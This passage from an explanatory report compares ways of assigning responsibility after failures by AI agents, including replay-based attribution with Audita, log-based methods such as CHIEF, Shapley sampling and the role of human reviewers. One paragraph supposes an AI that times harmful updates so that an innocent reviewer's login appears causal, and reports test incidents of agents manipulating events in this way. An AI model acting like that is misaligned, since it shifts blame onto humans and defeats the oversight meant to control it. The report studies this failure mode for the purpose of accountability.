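Here u is the noise, meaning the unexplained influences on the variable, and pa is the set of values of the variables that directly affect it. The suspicious reviewer satisfies this condition because more suspicion never turns a veto into an approval. The contrary reviewer can't satisfy it, because no single ordering of the noise values works both with and without a warning. Contrary days would have to have the higher values without a warning, when only they lead to a veto, and the lower values with one, when only the other days do. Assuming noise monotonicity therefore gives 57%.

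Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that some noise-monotonic model fits any set of observed probabilities. This makes the assumption of noise monotonicity easy to adopt but impossible to disprove from the data. The answer can also depend on how the values are ordered. With two values, either order gives the same answer, but the eight treatments in their sepsis simulation have 40,320 possible orders, and none is obviously right. They found similar patterns when they repeated that analysis with five more randomly chosen sets of orders, but in their Graph experiment some wrong orders caused large errors.

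Other assumptions fit the record equally well. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) assume that the noise in different circumstances is independent. We then can't infer anything about what the reviewer would have done with a warning from what they did without one, so the answer is 70%. The assumption is harmless for training an AI, which is their purpose, because the best policy is the same whether or not it holds. An inquiry into the outage, however, would have to choose between 57%, 70% and 100% with no evidence in the record to favor any of them.

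### Replaying the AI

With software we can sometimes avoid these assumptions by running it again with the same random numbers and one thing changed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use this to assign responsibility among AI agents that work together. In their system, also called Audita, each message carries its author's signature, a list of the messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. After a failure, Audita works in three steps:

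1. It discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome. Billy's throw would go at this point, because his stone never hit the bottle.
2. It grades the remaining causes using Halpern's later definition. The degree is 1 divided by the number of messages changed plus the number held fixed.
3. It removes each supposed cause, runs the events again, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.

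To replay a run exactly, the operator must fix the models' weights, the random seeds and the simulated environment, and run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several together changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't control all of this, so it has to repeat the replay many times and accept a statistical estimate.

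Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems. A planner divides the work, three solvers each produce an answer, an aggregator combines the answers and a verifier checks the result. They ran three sets of 480 cases with deliberately inserted faults and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
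|---|---|
| Language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Remove one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, causes only | 0.408 |
| Audita, causes and duties, with the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, causes and duties, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

The causal part of Audita does no better than removing one step at a time. The improvement comes from an added layer that counts an agent as culpable only if it also broke a stated duty, such as the aggregator's duty to combine the answers by a declared rule. But the degrees Du and Chen count as correct take the same duties into account, so the test favours a method that uses them. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

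The test also shows how poorly a single culprit fits these failures. In 138 of 145, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible.

Their second test uses a simulated robot facility, with types of incident based on 42 real accident reports. Audita computed exactly the right degrees of responsibility for all five main types, including overdetermined accidents and harm caused by a missing command to halt. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models always named someone, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Du and Chen built these incidents and derived the correct answers from the theory that Audita applies, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program applies the theory correctly.

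The search takes 0.92 seconds with eight candidate causes and 62 seconds with 14, so each added candidate roughly doubles the time. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. Audita also can't detect anything agents do outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off that channel, Audita missed some responsibility but never assigned any agent too much.

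Suppose an AI releases a harmful update only if the reviewer has logged in that day. Logging in then passes the but-for test, and an accurate replay confirms it. Du and Chen ran 600 incidents in which an agent manipulated events in ways like this. The innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, though the duty layer still cleared that party of blame. An AI could evidently give a human a high degree of responsibility without giving them any useful control.

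### Judging from the log alone

Often nobody can rerun the events, and only the log is available. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed tasks, in which human experts marked the agent and the step responsible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide each log into subtasks, map how information passed between steps, and work backwards from the failure. The paper compares this method, CHIEF, with a language model that only reads the log and with FAMAS, which replays the task many times and looks for actions that tend to accompany failure. All three methods had access to the correct answer to the task.

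| Method | Agent and step found, 58 logs from one hand-built system | Agent and step found, 126 logs from generated systems | Tokens per log, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the log | 50% and 5% | 61% and 13% | 22,000 |
| FAMAS | 62% and 41% | 56% and 24% | 432,000 |
| CHIEF | 78% and 29% | 77% and 52% | 55,000 |

CHIEF usually does best, and on the logs from the hand-built system it costs about an eighth as much as FAMAS. But replay was better at finding the exact step in those logs, which are longer. CHIEF doesn't rerun the system, so its counterfactuals are only the language model's predictions of what would have happened. The benchmark defines the culprit as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, so it can't represent shared responsibility.

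Du and Chen tested a version of Audita without replays on the same logs. It identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than a language model reading the log, which suggests that the replays matter more than the formal definitions. Models newer than those in either study may do better.

### Sampling the Shapley value

Where replay or simulation is possible, sampling can reduce the computation needed to estimate the Shapley value. Li and colleagues apply this method to the successive actions of a single AI. They treat each action as a player, so a task with 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. They draw a few coalitions at random, replace the actions in each with what a baseline policy would do, simulate the result and compare the rewards. Each simulation improves the estimate for every action, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps times the number of samples.

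Sampling doesn't remove the need to choose a baseline. In one example, an AI takes 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the baseline is random actions, all the steps get similar credit. If it is a policy that always heads straight for the goal, the steps after the door get almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

Li and colleagues also found that performance fell on long tasks in which every step had to be right. Almost every random replacement makes such a task fail, so most simulations provide little information. An approval process that needs many signatures has the same structure. The tests used small simulated worlds, not language-model agents.

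### Nobody can replay the reviewer

A company can restart an AI from a saved state, but it can't erase a human reviewer's memory of what happened and have them decide again. Some questions about human control can be answered without rerunning the reviewer's decision. To find out whether a veto would have stopped an update, we set the reviewer's choice to "veto" and replay the software, including any attempt by the AI to submit the update again. If the reviewer acts only once, this requires no theory of how they decide, and neither does computing what they can enforce or their empowerment.

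We do need such a theory to work out how the reviewer would have responded to different advice, or with a different wish of their own. Both goal-based power and the share of the AI's influence that runs through the reviewer depend on those responses. Du and Chen count human supervisors among the parties that Audita can assess, but their experiments used language models and simulated machines. The clinician in Triantafyllou and colleagues' sepsis study was a program whose trust in the AI was a single number. We can work out how that clinician would have responded in other circumstances only because the researchers had already specified its behavior.

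The alternative is to experiment on real reviewers. A company can vary the AI's warnings at random or plant flawed updates, much as Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of its study of permission prompts. This shows how reviewers respond on average, but for a single day it gives only a range, from 57% to 100% in the warning example.

The range is narrower when the reviewer is more predictable. Suppose the reviewer vetoes 2% of a certain kind of update without a warning and 95% with one. If such an update went out without a warning, the probability that a warning would have led to a veto is between 95% and 97%, whichever model is true. A company could therefore narrow the range by recording whatever helps to predict a veto, such as the type of update and the length of the queue. However, planted updates work only if reviewers don't recognise them, and a reviewer who has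 just caught one may be more careful with the next update.
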